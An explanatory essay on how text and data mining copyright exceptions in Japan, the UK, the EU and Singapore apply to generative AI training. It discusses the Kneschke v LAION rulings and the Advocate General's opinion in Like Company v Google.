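# How text and data mining exceptions came to be applied to generative AI, and what this shows about legal definitions

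## Text and data mining laws and how training a model differs from mining

Text and data mining (TDM) is the automated analysis of large amounts of digital text or data to find patterns, trends or other information. A biologist who runs a program over fifty thousand papers to find every gene that their authors link to a disease is mining, and so is a linguist who counts how often newspapers used the word "recession". A program needs a copy of a text to analyse it, and copyright lets the author or publisher control copying. Japan, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Singapore therefore each passed a TDM exception between 2009 and 2021, which lets someone copy protected works for mining without the owner's permission.

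Generative models, which developers train on existing works to produce new text, images, sound or code, came into wide public use in 2022. Training them also requires a lot of copying, and developers, publishers, courts and governments have disagreed ever since about whether the mining exceptions cover it. The EU's highest court now has a case on the subject, *Like Company v Google*, which Deccan Chronicle's *Google Gemini May Break Press Copyright Rules* (2026) describes as the first on generative AI to reach it. A Hungarian publisher complains that Google used its news articles to train the Gemini chatbot and to answer users' questions. The court may not rule on training, because its Advocate General, who advises the judges but cannot bind them, considers the two questions on training inadmissible. One of his reasons, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release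 *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), is that no evidence shows that Google trained Gemini on this publisher's articles.

### Copyright, copies and exceptions

Mining involves one of an author's exclusive rights, the reproduction right, which is the right to make or allow copies of a work. Legislators have defined it broadly. Article 2 of the EU's 2001 copyright directive covers "direct or indirect, temporary or permanent" copying of a work, in whole or in part, so even a file held in a computer's memory for a second can count as a copy.

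A dispute over an early form of newspaper mining raised the question of how small an extract can infringe copyright. Infopaq, a Danish media-monitoring company, scanned newspapers, turned the scans into text, searched the text for words its customers had chosen, and printed each hit with the five words on either side. The newspapers' association objected. According to Telif Akademi's summary, *Judgment of the Court of 16 July 2009, C-5/08, Infopaq I* (2009), the Danish court asked the EU court whether storing and printing such an eleven-word extract was reproduction "in part". The EU court reasoned that parts of a work get the same protection as the whole because they share its originality, in a passage reprinted in IPPT's *Infopaq v DDF* (2009). Copying eleven words can therefore infringe if they carry the author's own creative choices.

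A person can read a newspaper without copying it, but for a program to read it, someone must fetch the file, load it into memory, and usually save it and normalise it, which means putting every text into the same format. The EU law that contains the mining exceptions, *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), gives normalisation as an example of when mining involves reproduction (recital 8). Recital 9 adds that copyright does not protect facts and data as such, and that anyone may mine them freely. A newspaper's owner therefore has a claim over the copies a researcher needed to find out that use of the word "recession" peaked in 2009, but not over that fact.

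Margoni and Kretschmer (2022), in *A Deeper Look into the EU Text and Data Mining Exceptions*, argue that nobody should need an exception to extract information from a protected work. In their view, a legislature that grants one concedes that owners could otherwise forbid the extraction, and so gives them some control over facts.

EU law already exempted certain technical copies from the reproduction right. Under Article 5(1) of *Directive 2001/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), a copy qualifies if it is transient or incidental, is essential to a technological process, serves only a network transmission or a lawful use, and has no independent economic significance. The standard example is the copy a web browser keeps while someone reads a page. A collection of texts made for mining usually does not qualify, because researchers have to keep the texts if they want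 to rerun an analysis or let others check it.

An exception is the legislature's permission for a use that would otherwise need a licence, which the owner could refuse or charge for. The three-step test, which nearly every country has accepted by treaty, limits exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. Article 7(2) of Directive 2019/790 applies the test to the EU's mining exceptions.

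### What the four laws permit

Japan legislated first, adding Article 47-7 to its Copyright Act in 2009. An older version of Japanese Law Translation's *Copyright Act* (1970) has the article in English. In 2018 the Diet, Japan's parliament, replaced it with Article 30-4, which is in the current version of the same translation. The British government added section 29A to the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* through the *Copyright and Rights in Performances (Research, Education, Libraries and Archives) Regulations 2014*. The EU followed in April 2019. Singapore's new Act took effect on 21 November 2021, according to *Commencement of the Copyright Act* (2021) by IPOS, the country's intellectual property office. Section 243 defines computational data analysis, and section 244 sets the conditions for it. LawPlayer reproduces the two sections in *Interpretation* and *Copying or communicating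 for computational data analysis*, respectively.

| Law | Who may copy | For what purpose | On what conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Article 47-7 (2009) | Anyone | Data analysis "by means of a computer": "extraction, comparison, classification, or other statistical analysis" | Only as far as necessary; no copying of databases compiled for data analysts |
| Japan, Article 30-4 (2018) | Anyone | Any use whose purpose is not "to personally enjoy or cause another person to enjoy" the work's thoughts or sentiments; data analysis is a listed example | Only as far as necessary; the use must not "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner" |
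| UK, section 29A (2014) | Anyone with lawful access | "computational analysis of anything recorded in the work", solely for non-commercial research | Acknowledgement where practicable; no passing copies on and no other use of them without the owner's consent |
| EU, Articles 2(2) and 3 (2019) | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions with lawful access | TDM, meaning "any automated analytical technique" that serves to generate information, for scientific research | Secure storage of the copies |
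| EU, Articles 2(2) and 4 (2019) | Anyone with lawful access | TDM for any purpose | The owner has not opted out; the miner keeps copies only as long as mining requires |
| Singapore, sections 243 and 244 (2021) | Anyone with lawful access | "computational data analysis", including the use of works as examples "to improve the functioning of a computer program" | No other use; supply to others only to verify results or for joint research; limits on copying from pirated sources |

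The EU definition covers a very wide range of techniques. Article 2(2) includes "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form", so long as the aim is to generate information, and it mentions patterns, trends and correlations only as examples. Margoni and Kretschmer read this as covering most machine learning, including methods that did not exist in 2019. The exceptions are limited instead by who is mining and whether the owner has opted out. Article 3 applies to universities, research institutes, libraries, museums and similar bodies. A research body qualifies if it works on a non-profit basis or under a public-interest mission, and if no company that controls it gets preferential access to the results. Everyone else has to rely on the general exception in Article 4, which does not cover works whose owners have opted out by reserving their rights. Recital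 18 recognises only machine-readable reservations for material that the owner has put online, and it counts metadata and a website's terms and conditions as machine-readable.

The British exception, section 29A, has no opt-out because it covers only non-commercial research. A company that mines for profit falls outside it, whatever technique the company uses and however little harm it does. Publishers cannot override the exception by contract, so a term in a subscription agreement that forbids copying for non-commercial analysis has no force. Directive 2019/790 protects Article 3 from contract terms in the same way, but not Article 4. Ratmelia (2022), a data librarian at Singapore Management University, notes that Singapore's exception is open to commercial users and that contracts cannot exclude it.

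The "lawful access" condition requires that the person mining a work was entitled to read it. In the EU, it covers subscriptions, open-access licences and whatever is freely available online (recital 14). Under the illustrations in Singapore's law, someone who gets round a paywall or breaks a database's valid terms of use does not have lawful access. A miner in Singapore who copies from an infringing copy can rely on the exception only if they did not know it was infringing, or if using infringing copies is necessary for a purpose prescribed by regulations. If the copy came from a flagrantly infringing website, not knowing is enough only if the miner had no reasonable way of knowing. Japan's Article 30-4 has no lawful-access condition and no opt-out.

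Singapore was also the only one of the four countries that already had fair use, a flexible defence under which a court weighs the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market case by case. The data mining industry found fair use too unpredictable to plan around, and a public consultation on a specific exception began in 2016, as Reed Smith's *Text and data mining in Singapore* recounts.

On 1 January 2019, Japan replaced Article 47-7 of its Copyright Act with the broader Article 30-4. Under Article 47-7, a company could copy works into a dataset for its own analysis. A Japanese law firm's commentary, STORIA Law's *Evolving Paradise for Machine Learning*, lists three things the company could not do: build a dataset for other people's models and sell or publish it, sell the dataset together with a model already trained on it, or share the dataset inside a consortium. The new article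 made all three lawful. Whereas Article 47-7 covered a specific activity, statistical analysis by computer, Article 30-4 permits any use that is not meant to let anybody enjoy what the work expresses. Lawyers call this the non-enjoyment purpose, and the new text includes data analysis as one example. Some of the old limits remained. In April 2018, an official of the Agency for Cultural Affairs told a Diet committee that databases made for analysts, which Article 47-7 had excluded, would fall under the new proviso against unreasonable harm.

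### What miners were doing at the time

When legislators wrote these laws, mining mostly meant three kinds of work. People searched large bodies of writing, above all scientific papers, for facts and connections that no one could find by reading. They counted things such as words, names or citations and tracked the counts over time. They also trained classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories, such as spam or not spam, or angry and contented customers. In IPOS's *Legislative changes to strengthen Singapore's copyright regime* (2021), the ministry that introduced Singapore's bill gave sentiment analysis, mining and the training of machine learning as examples, and the illustration in section 243 is a program trained on images to recognise images.

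Developers train classifiers in much the same way as chatbots. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, a 2025 report on generative training, explains the method using a formula that predicts a company's sales from its advertising budget. The programmer starts with more or less arbitrary numbers, say sales = 2 × advertising + 5,000. A program compares the formula's predictions with past years' figures and changes the numbers to reduce the error, perhaps to 50 × advertising + 7,500. Training an image classifier repeats the same steps with millions of numbers instead of two, and labelled photographs instead of sales figures.

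Mining produced statements about the works, such as a list of relevant papers, a frequency curve or a label. University guidance still assumes this. The University of Sheffield's *Text and Data Mining (TDM)* tells researchers never to share the texts they have copied under section 29A, but says they can normally publish findings such as frequency data. CopyrightUser's *Text & Data Mining*, a British guide to copyright for the public, described researchers who mine as allies of copyright owners, since their tools may raise the value of a publisher's catalogue. Recital 17 of the EU directive rests on the same belief. It says that the harm to owners from the research exception "would be minimal" and that member states should therefore not provide compensation.

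The boundary was already a little blurred. STORIA Law's examples of what Japan's new article would permit include datasets for an automatic translation engine, which writes whole sentences, and for an image generation model. These examples don't show how much the lawmakers knew about such systems. Even so, miners in the 2010s typically gave the public a finding, and anyone who wanted to read the works had to go to the works themselves.

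### How developers train a language model, and where copies arise

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes a stretch of text and assigns each item in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the U.S. Copyright Office's example, from the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, a good model given "it was the age of wisdom, it was the age of" puts a high probability on "foolishness". A chatbot writes by choosing a probable next item, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers build a language model in roughly five steps.

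1. They collect text. Automated programs called crawlers download web pages, and developers add books, articles, code and collections that others have already assembled. Each download is a complete copy of the work, normally on disk, and lawyers on every side tend to agree that it is a reproduction.

2. They clean it. Software strips out menus and advertisements, throws away duplicates and spam, and converts everything to one format. The cleaned version is a further copy, and a team that experiments with different filters will save several. This is the normalising that recital 8 of the EU directive describes.

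3. They split it into tokens. A neural network works on numbers, so a program cuts the text into words, pieces of words and punctuation marks and swaps each for a number from a fixed list. The result looks nothing like an article. Anyone with the list can turn it back into the article, though, which makes it a copy in another notation.

4. They adjust the weights. At the start the weights are random and the predictions worthless. A training program loads a batch of token sequences into memory, lets the model assign its probabilities, and looks up which token really came next. The error, or loss, for one token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model had given to the right answer. If "foolishness" got 0.2, the loss is 1.61; if it got 0.3, the loss is 1.20. The program shifts every weight slightly in whichever direction lowers the total loss and goes on to the next batch, until it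 has worked through the collection. Copies arise in memory throughout, and the token files sit on storage that the training machines share. The text provides both the question and the answer, so nobody has to label anything by hand, and this is what lets developers use so much of it.

5. They fine-tune the model. The network that comes out of the fourth step continues documents; it does not reliably answer questions. Developers train it further on a smaller, chosen set, such as example conversations and answers that human raters preferred. That set needs collecting, cleaning and splitting as well, so the first four steps repeat on a small scale, and any protected works in the set go through another round of copying.

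The finished model consists of weights. Whether the weights contain copies of the training texts depends on how much the model has memorised, which both engineers and courts have examined. Lawyers therefore tend to treat the model separately from the process that produced it. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, on the Like Company case, Szpunar (2026) considers the preparatory stages and the training run together, and the trained model under a separate heading. He holds that training involves acts of reproduction.

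American lawyers, who have no TDM exception and argue about fair use instead, find copying at similar points. Mondaq's *US Copyright Office Issues Part 3 Pre-Publication Report on Generative AI* identifies the acquisition and curation of datasets, the first two steps above. Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises the Copyright Office's view that deleting the texts after training does not change whether the developer infringed. In the EU, if training counts as mining, Article 4(2) lets a developer keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. It is unclear whether that covers a company that keeps its cleaned dataset for next year's model.

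### The same million articles, twice

Suppose that in 2016 a group at a British university wants to chart how the vocabulary of economic news has changed. Its library subscribes to a newspaper archive, and the group downloads a million articles from the past fifteen years, each about 600 words long, for a total of 600 million words. A program removes page headers and other text that isn't part of the articles, converts the rest to lower case, splits it into words and counts them. For each month, it divides the number of times each word appears by the total number of words the papers printed that month. "Austerity" might rise from two occurrences per million words to ninety. With 50,000 different words and 180 months, the result is a table of nine million numbers.

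Nobody could rebuild an article from that table, and nobody would read it instead of a newspaper. Section 29A clearly covers the project because the group has lawful access and no commercial purpose, as long as it acknowledges its source and does not share the articles.

Now suppose that a company uses the same million articles to train a chatbot. In practice it would mix them with far more text, but that would not change how it treats these articles. The company downloads them, removes headers, footers and other page elements, saves the result and splits it into small units. Up to that point, both projects reproduce the same works in the same way, and an observer who saw only the files could hardly tell them apart.

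Mining and training are also closer in how they extract patterns than they may seem. Suppose the university group, having counted single words, goes on to count pairs and finds that "rates" follows "interest" in 60% of cases. Linguists made such tables long before generative AI. A table of pairs is already a weak language model. It can generate text by repeatedly choosing the next word in proportion to the counts, though the result is gibberish after five or six words. A modern model's sentences make sense because it takes thousands of preceding tokens into account instead of one, and holds the regularities in weights instead of in a table. Counting does not become a different technical operation at any point between the two. It is therefore hard to argue that a phrase like "any automated analytical technique" covers the chart but not the chatbot.

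Generative AI changes what reaches the public. The university group publishes a chart about newspapers, while the company's chatbot writes about the same subjects as newspapers for people who might otherwise read them. Someone who wants to understand the bank rescues of 2008 can ask the chatbot and never open the newspaper's paid archive. The old view of the miner as the publisher's ally does not fit this case well. The model may also occasionally reproduce a passage of an article nearly word for word.

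Training causes only part of this competition, as the Like Company case shows. Gemini's developers combine the model with retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches current web pages when a user asks a question and gives them to the model to use in its answer. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the Advocate General thinks that a chatbot can breach press publishers' rights if its answers let readers skip the article, or if it gets its material from behind a paywall, but that anyone may use the facts in the article. The copying at issue there happens when the user asks the question. It would happen even if the company had never trained on a newspaper, and a model trained only on articles up to 2016 cannot report this morning's news. Training on the million articles threatens a narrower range of income, namely sales of archives, background pieces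 and explainers, perhaps of columns in a recognisable style, and the fees a newspaper could charge for the training itself. The size of these losses is an empirical question, and it probably differs between a news agency and a magazine of essays.

The four laws treat the two projects differently. In Britain, section 29A does not cover the company because it is commercial, even if it only wanted the chart, while a university that trained a chatbot purely for non-commercial research might be covered. In the EU the company needs Article 4, so the first things to check are whether the newspaper had opted out and whether training counts as TDM. In Singapore the outcome would depend largely on how the company got past the subscription page. Japan's exception is the only one whose text requires a court to consider the harm to the owner. In the EU, courts consider that harm under the three-step test,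 and the definition of mining does not mention what the miner does with the results.

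## The view that the exceptions cover generative training as written

Many lawyers think the EU's Directive 2019/790 already permits generative training, whether or not anyone intended it to. On their reading, training a chatbot fits the definition of mining in Article 2(2), so Article 4 permits the copying on its usual conditions. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio, 2026), a study that Google funded, takes this position. So does Euroconsumers (2026), a consumer organisation, which asks the Commission to resist attempts to narrow the exceptions for generative training, implying that they cover it now.

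### The argument from the wording

The disputed words are "analytical" and "information", because a company that trains a chatbot does not seem to be analysing anything or finding anything out. Nobody disputes that training is automated or that the texts are digital.

A small calculation supports this view. The university group in the earlier example counted word pairs and found that "rates" follows "interest" in 60% of cases. A training program reaches the same figure without counting. It starts with a guess, p, for the probability that "rates" comes next. The loss is −ln p when "rates" does come next and −ln(1 − p) when it doesn't, so the average loss over the whole archive is −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p). A guess of 0.5 gives 0.693 and a guess of 0.9 gives 0.984. The lowest value, 0.673, occurs where 0.6/p equals 0.4/(1 − p), which is at p = 0.6, so a program that keeps lowering the loss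 ends there.

A language model cannot store a separate frequency for every possible run of words, because there are far more possible runs than weights. Training therefore has to find regularities that hold across many texts, which can fairly be described as analysis. The resulting weights can be used to compute how likely any word is in any context, so they amount to a very large, compressed table of correlations.

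The wording on information is also loose. The European Commission's 2016 proposal for the directive referred to information "such as patterns, trends and correlations", and the final text replaced "such as" with "includes but is not limited to". Requiring mining to end in a finding a person can read, such as a chart or a list of genes, adds a condition to a definition that the drafters made more open.

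Whether training fits the definition of text and data mining depends largely on how training is described. The Hungarian court that referred *Like Company v Google* asked, in Mondaq's summary, about training "through tokenisation and the learning of linguistic patterns". That wording nearly repeats the definition, so training described that way falls within it. The same computation looks like something else when it is described as building a machine that writes news summaries.

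Critics have a stronger argument in the words "aimed at analysing". They can argue that a chatbot developer aims to produce text and that analysis is only a means. But the definition refers to the aim of the technique, not the aim of the company, and few commercial miners ever wanted knowledge for its own sake. If wanting a product took a developer outside the definition, standard examples of mining such as spam filters and sentiment classifiers would fall outside it too. Recital 18 of the directive lists "the development of new applications or technologies" among the purposes for which people mine. The definition contains no distinction that would exclude chatbots but still cover spam filters.

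Defenders of this reading add that it doesn't matter what the directive's drafters pictured, because legislators vote on words and the public can rely only on those words. The EU court has applied old copyright terms to new techniques before. In *Vereniging Openbare Bibliotheken v Stichting Leenrecht* (2016), it had to decide whether a library "lends" an e-book under rules dating from 1992. Szpunar, who was also the Advocate General in that case, urged an interpretation that keeps up with technology. The court held that lending can include e-books if only one reader at a time can use each copy.

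That precedent gives the view only limited support. The court extended the word because lending an e-book in this way works much like lending a paper book. A critic can accept that method but deny that generative training is similar enough to earlier text mining, since a chatbot and a word-frequency chart do very different things once they reach the public. The precedent supports reading an old text to fit new facts, but relying on it also invites a comparison of effects, which the textual argument is meant to avoid.

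The argument also has limits that its supporters tend to accept. Article 4 exempts only copying, and only when it is done for mining, as the law firm Hannes Snellman points out. It does not permit anyone to publish a work through a chatbot's answers. In The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don't allow all unlicensed AI* (2025), Eleonora Rosati, a copyright scholar who opposes the broad view, argues that the exceptions do not give general permission to develop AI without licences. Someone can accept that conclusion and still think that copying for a training run is mining.

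The textual argument is sometimes easier outside the EU. Singapore's definition expressly includes using works as examples to improve a computer program, which comes close to a literal description of training.

### The older argument that information was never protected

The textual argument rests on an older one, close to Margoni and Kretschmer's, that the exceptions merely confirm a freedom readers already had. The older argument relies on a rule in Article 9(2) of the TRIPS Agreement, the 1994 intellectual property treaty that binds members of the World Trade Organization. Under that rule, copyright protects expression but not "ideas, procedures, methods of operation or mathematical concepts as such". Scientists who campaigned for mining in the 2010s used the slogan "the right to read is the right to mine". On this view, someone who may read a thousand articles and take notes on them should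 also be free to have a computer take the notes.

The American scholar Matthew Sag made the argument more precise in *Copyright and Copy-Reliant Technology* (2009). He argued that copying which never conveys an author's expression to the public should generally not count as infringement. A search engine copies every page it indexes, but people do not read the index for the authors' expression. On this account, the number of intermediate copies a company stores does not matter.

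Applied to training, the claim would be that what passes into the weights belongs to no author, such as the grammar of English, the fact that "rates" tends to follow "interest", or what usually happens in the last chapter of a detective story. Others are free to imitate even an author's style. But copyright can protect a particular sentence, and *Infopaq*, the newspaper-clipping case, showed that an extract of eleven words can be protected. So the argument holds only to the extent that a model learns regularities without storing the sentences, which is an empirical question.

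The argument is not enough on its own in EU law, because the reproduction right has no general exemption for copies that nobody reads, such as a developer's intermediate copies. Rosati writes on The IPKat that there is no longer any doubt that AI training matters for copyright.

The older argument still bears on how broadly a court should read the exception. In *Infopaq* the EU court held that exceptions to the reproduction right must be interpreted strictly because they depart from a general rule. Two years later, in *Football Association Premier League v QC Leisure* (2011), it added that an interpretation must also leave the exception effective. If mining takes nothing from the author that copyright was meant to protect, there is less reason to be strict. Szpunar applies the same distinction to press publishers. He takes their special right to protect their investment and the form of an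 article. According to the court's press release, he denies that it gives them a monopoly over the news itself.

The two arguments have different consequences for opt-outs, which people who use both often overlook. If analysis never needed permission, an owner's refusal has no effect, but a developer who relies on Article 4 accepts that owners can refuse. Bonadio puts the arguments in order, contending first that training does not reproduce protected expression, and arguing in the alternative that Article 4 authorises any temporary copies unless the owner has validly opted out.

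### What the AI Act added

The most useful outside support for the textual view came from the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 13 June 2024. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting the reservations of rights that owners make under Article 4(3) of Directive 2019/790. According to Recital 105, developing large generative models takes vast amounts of text and images, and developers may make extensive use of mining techniques to retrieve and analyse them. Where an owner has reserved these rights, a provider needs permission to mine the work.

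An opt-out from an exception matters only to someone who could otherwise rely on the exception. If training did not count as mining, a developer would need a licence for every protected work, whether or not its owner had reserved any rights, and the policy for identifying reservations that Article 53 of the AI Act requires would be pointless. A developer could comply with Article 53 and still infringe copyright in nearly everything it copied. A legislature could write the law this way, but it would be strange not to say so.

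The people who wrote this duty also knew they were regulating generative AI. The Commission's 2021 draft contained no such duty. The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of copyright scholars, recounts that negotiators added it at the last stage, amid growing concern about how generative AI would affect creators' protection and pay.

American courts have ruled both ways on whether a later law can show what an earlier one meant. In *United States v Price* (1960), the Supreme Court called the views of a later Congress a hazardous basis for inferring what an earlier one intended. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v FCC* (1969), it gave great weight to later legislation that declares the meaning of an earlier statute. The two decisions can be reconciled, because declaring a statute's meaning is a legislative act and merely assuming it is not. The AI Act assumes that training is mining, but none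 of its provisions states this, and it does not amend Article 2(2) of the 2019 directive.

The Act is therefore almost worthless as evidence of what anyone intended in 2019. The Parliament that adopted it sat after the 2019 elections and was legislating on product safety. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, notes that the Act's definitions apply only for its own purposes and have no express bearing on EU intellectual property law.

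A court, however, has to apply both laws today and need not ask what people intended in 2019. EU judges try to read related laws so that they fit together and every provision has some effect. The Act therefore gives this view real support, though perhaps less than its supporters think. Recital 105 mentions mining for "the retrieval and analysis" of content, which can be read to mean that crawling and filtering are mining but the later adjustment of the weights is not. Article 53 would still have an effect on that reading, since an opt-out would stop the crawler. Under Recital 106, any provider that sells a model in the EU should also follow the policy, wherever the training took place. The duty therefore covers copying in countries where Article 4 of the directive may not apply, so it does not depend on Article 4 covering the provider's copying.

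This leaves a good argument that some part of building a generative model counts as mining, and a weaker one that all of it does.

### Kneschke v LAION: a court approves the dataset

The first European judgments to test the definition on AI came from Hamburg. LAION, a non-profit association based there, had published LAION-5B, a free dataset of almost six billion entries. Each entry pairs the web address of an image with a description of it. Developers have used such datasets to train image generators, which need both images and text describing them.

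LAION built the dataset from an existing collection of image addresses and descriptions. It downloaded the image at each address, used a program to estimate how well the image matched its description, and dropped the pairs that matched badly. It recorded the rest as text, so the dataset contained no pictures. Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, sued over one of these downloads, a watermarked preview of his photograph that LAION had fetched from an agency's website in 2021.

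The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION on 27 September 2024. It rejected the defence that the copy was temporary, because LAION had downloaded the file on purpose to analyse it. The general mining exception (Article 4 of the directive and section 44b of the German Copyright Act) seemed to the court to fit what LAION did, because checking a picture against its description is a search for correlations. But the court did not decide whether that exception applied, since the agency's terms of use forbade automated downloading and might have amounted to an opt-out. It decided the case on the research exception instead (Article 3 of the directive and section 60d of the German Act), which has no opt-out.

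The court held that making a dataset can count as research, even though a dataset produces no knowledge by itself, because research includes steps that prepare for later knowledge. LAION had given its dataset away, which suggested a non-commercial purpose, and companies' use of the dataset did not change this. Kneschke had also not shown that a company controlled LAION and got preferential access to its results.

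The Regional Court also considered the objection that the legislature did not have generative AI in mind in 2019. It did not think this was enough to justify narrowing an openly worded definition, and it cited Article 53 of the AI Act as confirmation that Article 4 covers the creation of training datasets.

On appeal, the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court upheld LAION's win on 10 December 2025 and went further. According to the law firm Freshfields, it held that both exceptions justified the download, and that the agency's reservation did not count because it was not machine-readable. The general exception is the one a commercial company would need.

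Freshfields reports this part of the judgment under the heading that reproduction for AI training purposes is TDM. That is a fair summary if the reader notices the word "purposes", because neither court had a training run before it. LAION's program determined that the description of Kneschke's photograph fitted it, which is classification, the ordinary mining of the 2010s. The dataset contains no pictures, so a company that wanted to train an image generator would have to download the photograph again from its web address and then use it to adjust the model's weights. Kneschke's claim did not concern that second copy, which another party would make for a different analysis.

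Both courts could thus have ruled for LAION while believing that generative training falls outside the definition. Their rulings do show that a copy made for analysis does not lose the exception merely because it will obviously be used later to build generative models. This matters in practice because a developer's crawling and filtering look much like LAION's.

A Hungarian ruling has the same limit. A commentary on Mondaq reports that the Budapest Court of Appeal treated large-scale scraping and indexing of websites as mining under Article 4. Indexing is what search engines do, and it does not include training.

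### Like Company v Google: the Advocate General's reading

*Like Company v Google* (C-250/25) raises the training question directly, but its facts are poorly suited to answering it. Like Company runs free Hungarian news websites funded by advertising. On 21 July 2023 one of them, balatonkornyeke.hu, reported that a singer called Kozsó dreamed of bringing freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. According to Rijo's account of the opinion, a user later asked Gemini to summarise the article, and the answer gave a pool's dimensions and volume and mentioned critics of the plan, none of which was in the article. A summary with invented details is poor evidence that Google trained a model on the article.

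Like Company relies on the press publishers' right in Article 15 of the 2019 directive, which covers the online use of press publications by internet companies, and claims no copyright in its articles. It alleges infringements between 13 June 2023 and 31 May 2024. The Hungarian court sent four questions to the EU Court of Justice in April 2025. Two of them concern whether training reproduces the works and, if so, whether Article 4 exempts it.

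Before the opinion appeared, the *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the Request for Preliminary Ruling* called the reference "factually murky" and urged caution. It also warned that a rash ruling could push Europe towards an economy of licences in which non-European multinationals offer AI as a service, without solving the problems of consent and revenue sharing. The hearing lasted six hours, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026). Guadamuz (2026) followed it and, in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, found one line of Szpunar's questions "particularly problematic"; the title suggests a worry that the Court would stop treating training and answers as separate matters. Guadamuz also co-wrote the study that Google funded.

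Szpunar's opinion of 3 November 2026 deals with training in what he calls the hypothetical part and with the chatbot's answers in the relevant part. He would declare the training questions inadmissible because there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on these articles and because, in his view, training is not an online use of a press publication, so the right that Like Company invokes does not cover it. He still answers the questions to assist the Court, but warns that his views on hypothetical matters are sometimes only provisional and reserves the right to refine them in later cases.

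He concludes that Article 4 generally permits the use of protected works to train a language model. He interprets the exception by its wording, context and purpose, as the EU court does with any provision, and finds that the three-step test does not call for a different result. Readers can check in the directive how much wording, context and purpose each contribute.

The wording supports this view. The strongest argument from context is that Article 2(2) defines mining once for both exceptions. If a court excluded generative training from the definition to stop Google relying on Article 4, it would also stop universities relying on Article 3, even for a small model that a linguistics department trains for study and never releases. Article 4 also lets owners opt out of commercial mining, which makes it less urgent to protect them through a narrow definition.

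Purpose is the least certain of the three. Recital 18 says the general exception should give legal certainty to miners and "encourage innovation also in the private sector", and a developer of language models can fairly claim to be innovating in this way. Yet recital 8 describes mining "with a view to gaining new knowledge and discovering new trends". A chatbot company gains a product from training, and even the company cannot read most of whatever knowledge the weights contain. Recital 18 concerns whom the exception should help and recital 8 concerns what mining is for, so a judge could emphasize either without misreading the directive.

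Szpunar's permission has conditions. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that developers may not collect from evidently illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries (unauthorised online collections of books and papers), and may not get round technical protection. They must also respect opt-outs. Google summed up the opinion more loosely. AFP's *la justice européenne appelée à trancher sur les atteintes à la presse* (2026) reports a spokesperson as saying that the Advocate General recognises that EU law allows AI training on publicly accessible information, and that Google lets publishers object to the use of their content. But publicly accessible information includes books on pirate sites, which the opinion does not let developers collect.

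The most detailed criticism so far concerns the opinion's economics. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) counts 34 points out of 239 that contain claims about the market, 18 of them without a source. Some of these concern training, such as the claims that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing income. If Schrepel is right, the opinion's weighing of publishers' and developers' interests is weaker than it looks. The criticism does not affect the opinion's reading of the definition, because whether an "automated analytical technique" includes training does not depend on whether publishers can bargain.

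The Court had not ruled by early December 2026, when Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, listed the case as under deliberation. AFP expected a judgment within about six months of the opinion and notes that the judges usually follow their Advocate General. If they followed him completely, they would decline to answer the training questions. His reading of Article 4 would then remain non-binding advice until someone brings a case and can show that a developer trained on their work.

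## The view that the exceptions were stretched past their purpose

The wording of the directive largely supports Szpunar's reading, so lawyers who disagree with him tend to start from the purpose of the mining exceptions. They argue that legislators excused the copying because miners wanted facts about works, and that companies now rely on the same excuse to build machines that produce more works. Under the European doctrine of teleological reduction, a court declines to apply a provision to a case that its words cover but its purpose does not. The Hamburg Regional Court refused to narrow the German exception in this way in the LAION case.

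### Facts in works and expression in works

Tim Dornis, a law professor, and Sebastian Stober, a computer scientist, gave the best-known version of the argument in *Urheberrecht und Training generativer KI-Modelle* (2024), a study that a German alliance of authors' and artists' associations commissioned. They distinguish a text's semantic information, which is what it conveys (for instance, that a drug lowers blood pressure), from its syntactic information, which is the author's choice and order of words. Miners want the semantic information. Chatbot developers also need the syntactic information, because a program that had only the facts could not write a sentence. Copyright protects an author's arrangement of words but not the facts, so on this view generative training, unlike mining, takes what belongs to the author.

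The comparative lawyer Nicola Lucchi makes a similar argument in *Generative AI and Copyright* (2025), a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. Lucchi writes that the mining exception was not designed for the "expressive and synthetic nature" of generative training, and that applying it there risks distorting its purpose. The Parliament published the study with a disclaimer that the opinions are the author's own.

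The distinction is partly right. If the words in each of the archive's million newspaper articles were shuffled, the chart of how often newspapers wrote "austerity" would be the same, but a chatbot trained on the shuffled archive would write nonsense. The chatbot, unlike the chart, depends on what the journalists contributed as writers.

Some of the most ordinary mining programs also learn from word order. A program that searches papers for links between genes has to distinguish "gene A suppresses gene B" from the reverse, which it could not do if the words were shuffled. A filter that flags angry customers has to detect the "not" in front of "happy". The use of syntactic information therefore cannot be what separates mining from generative training.

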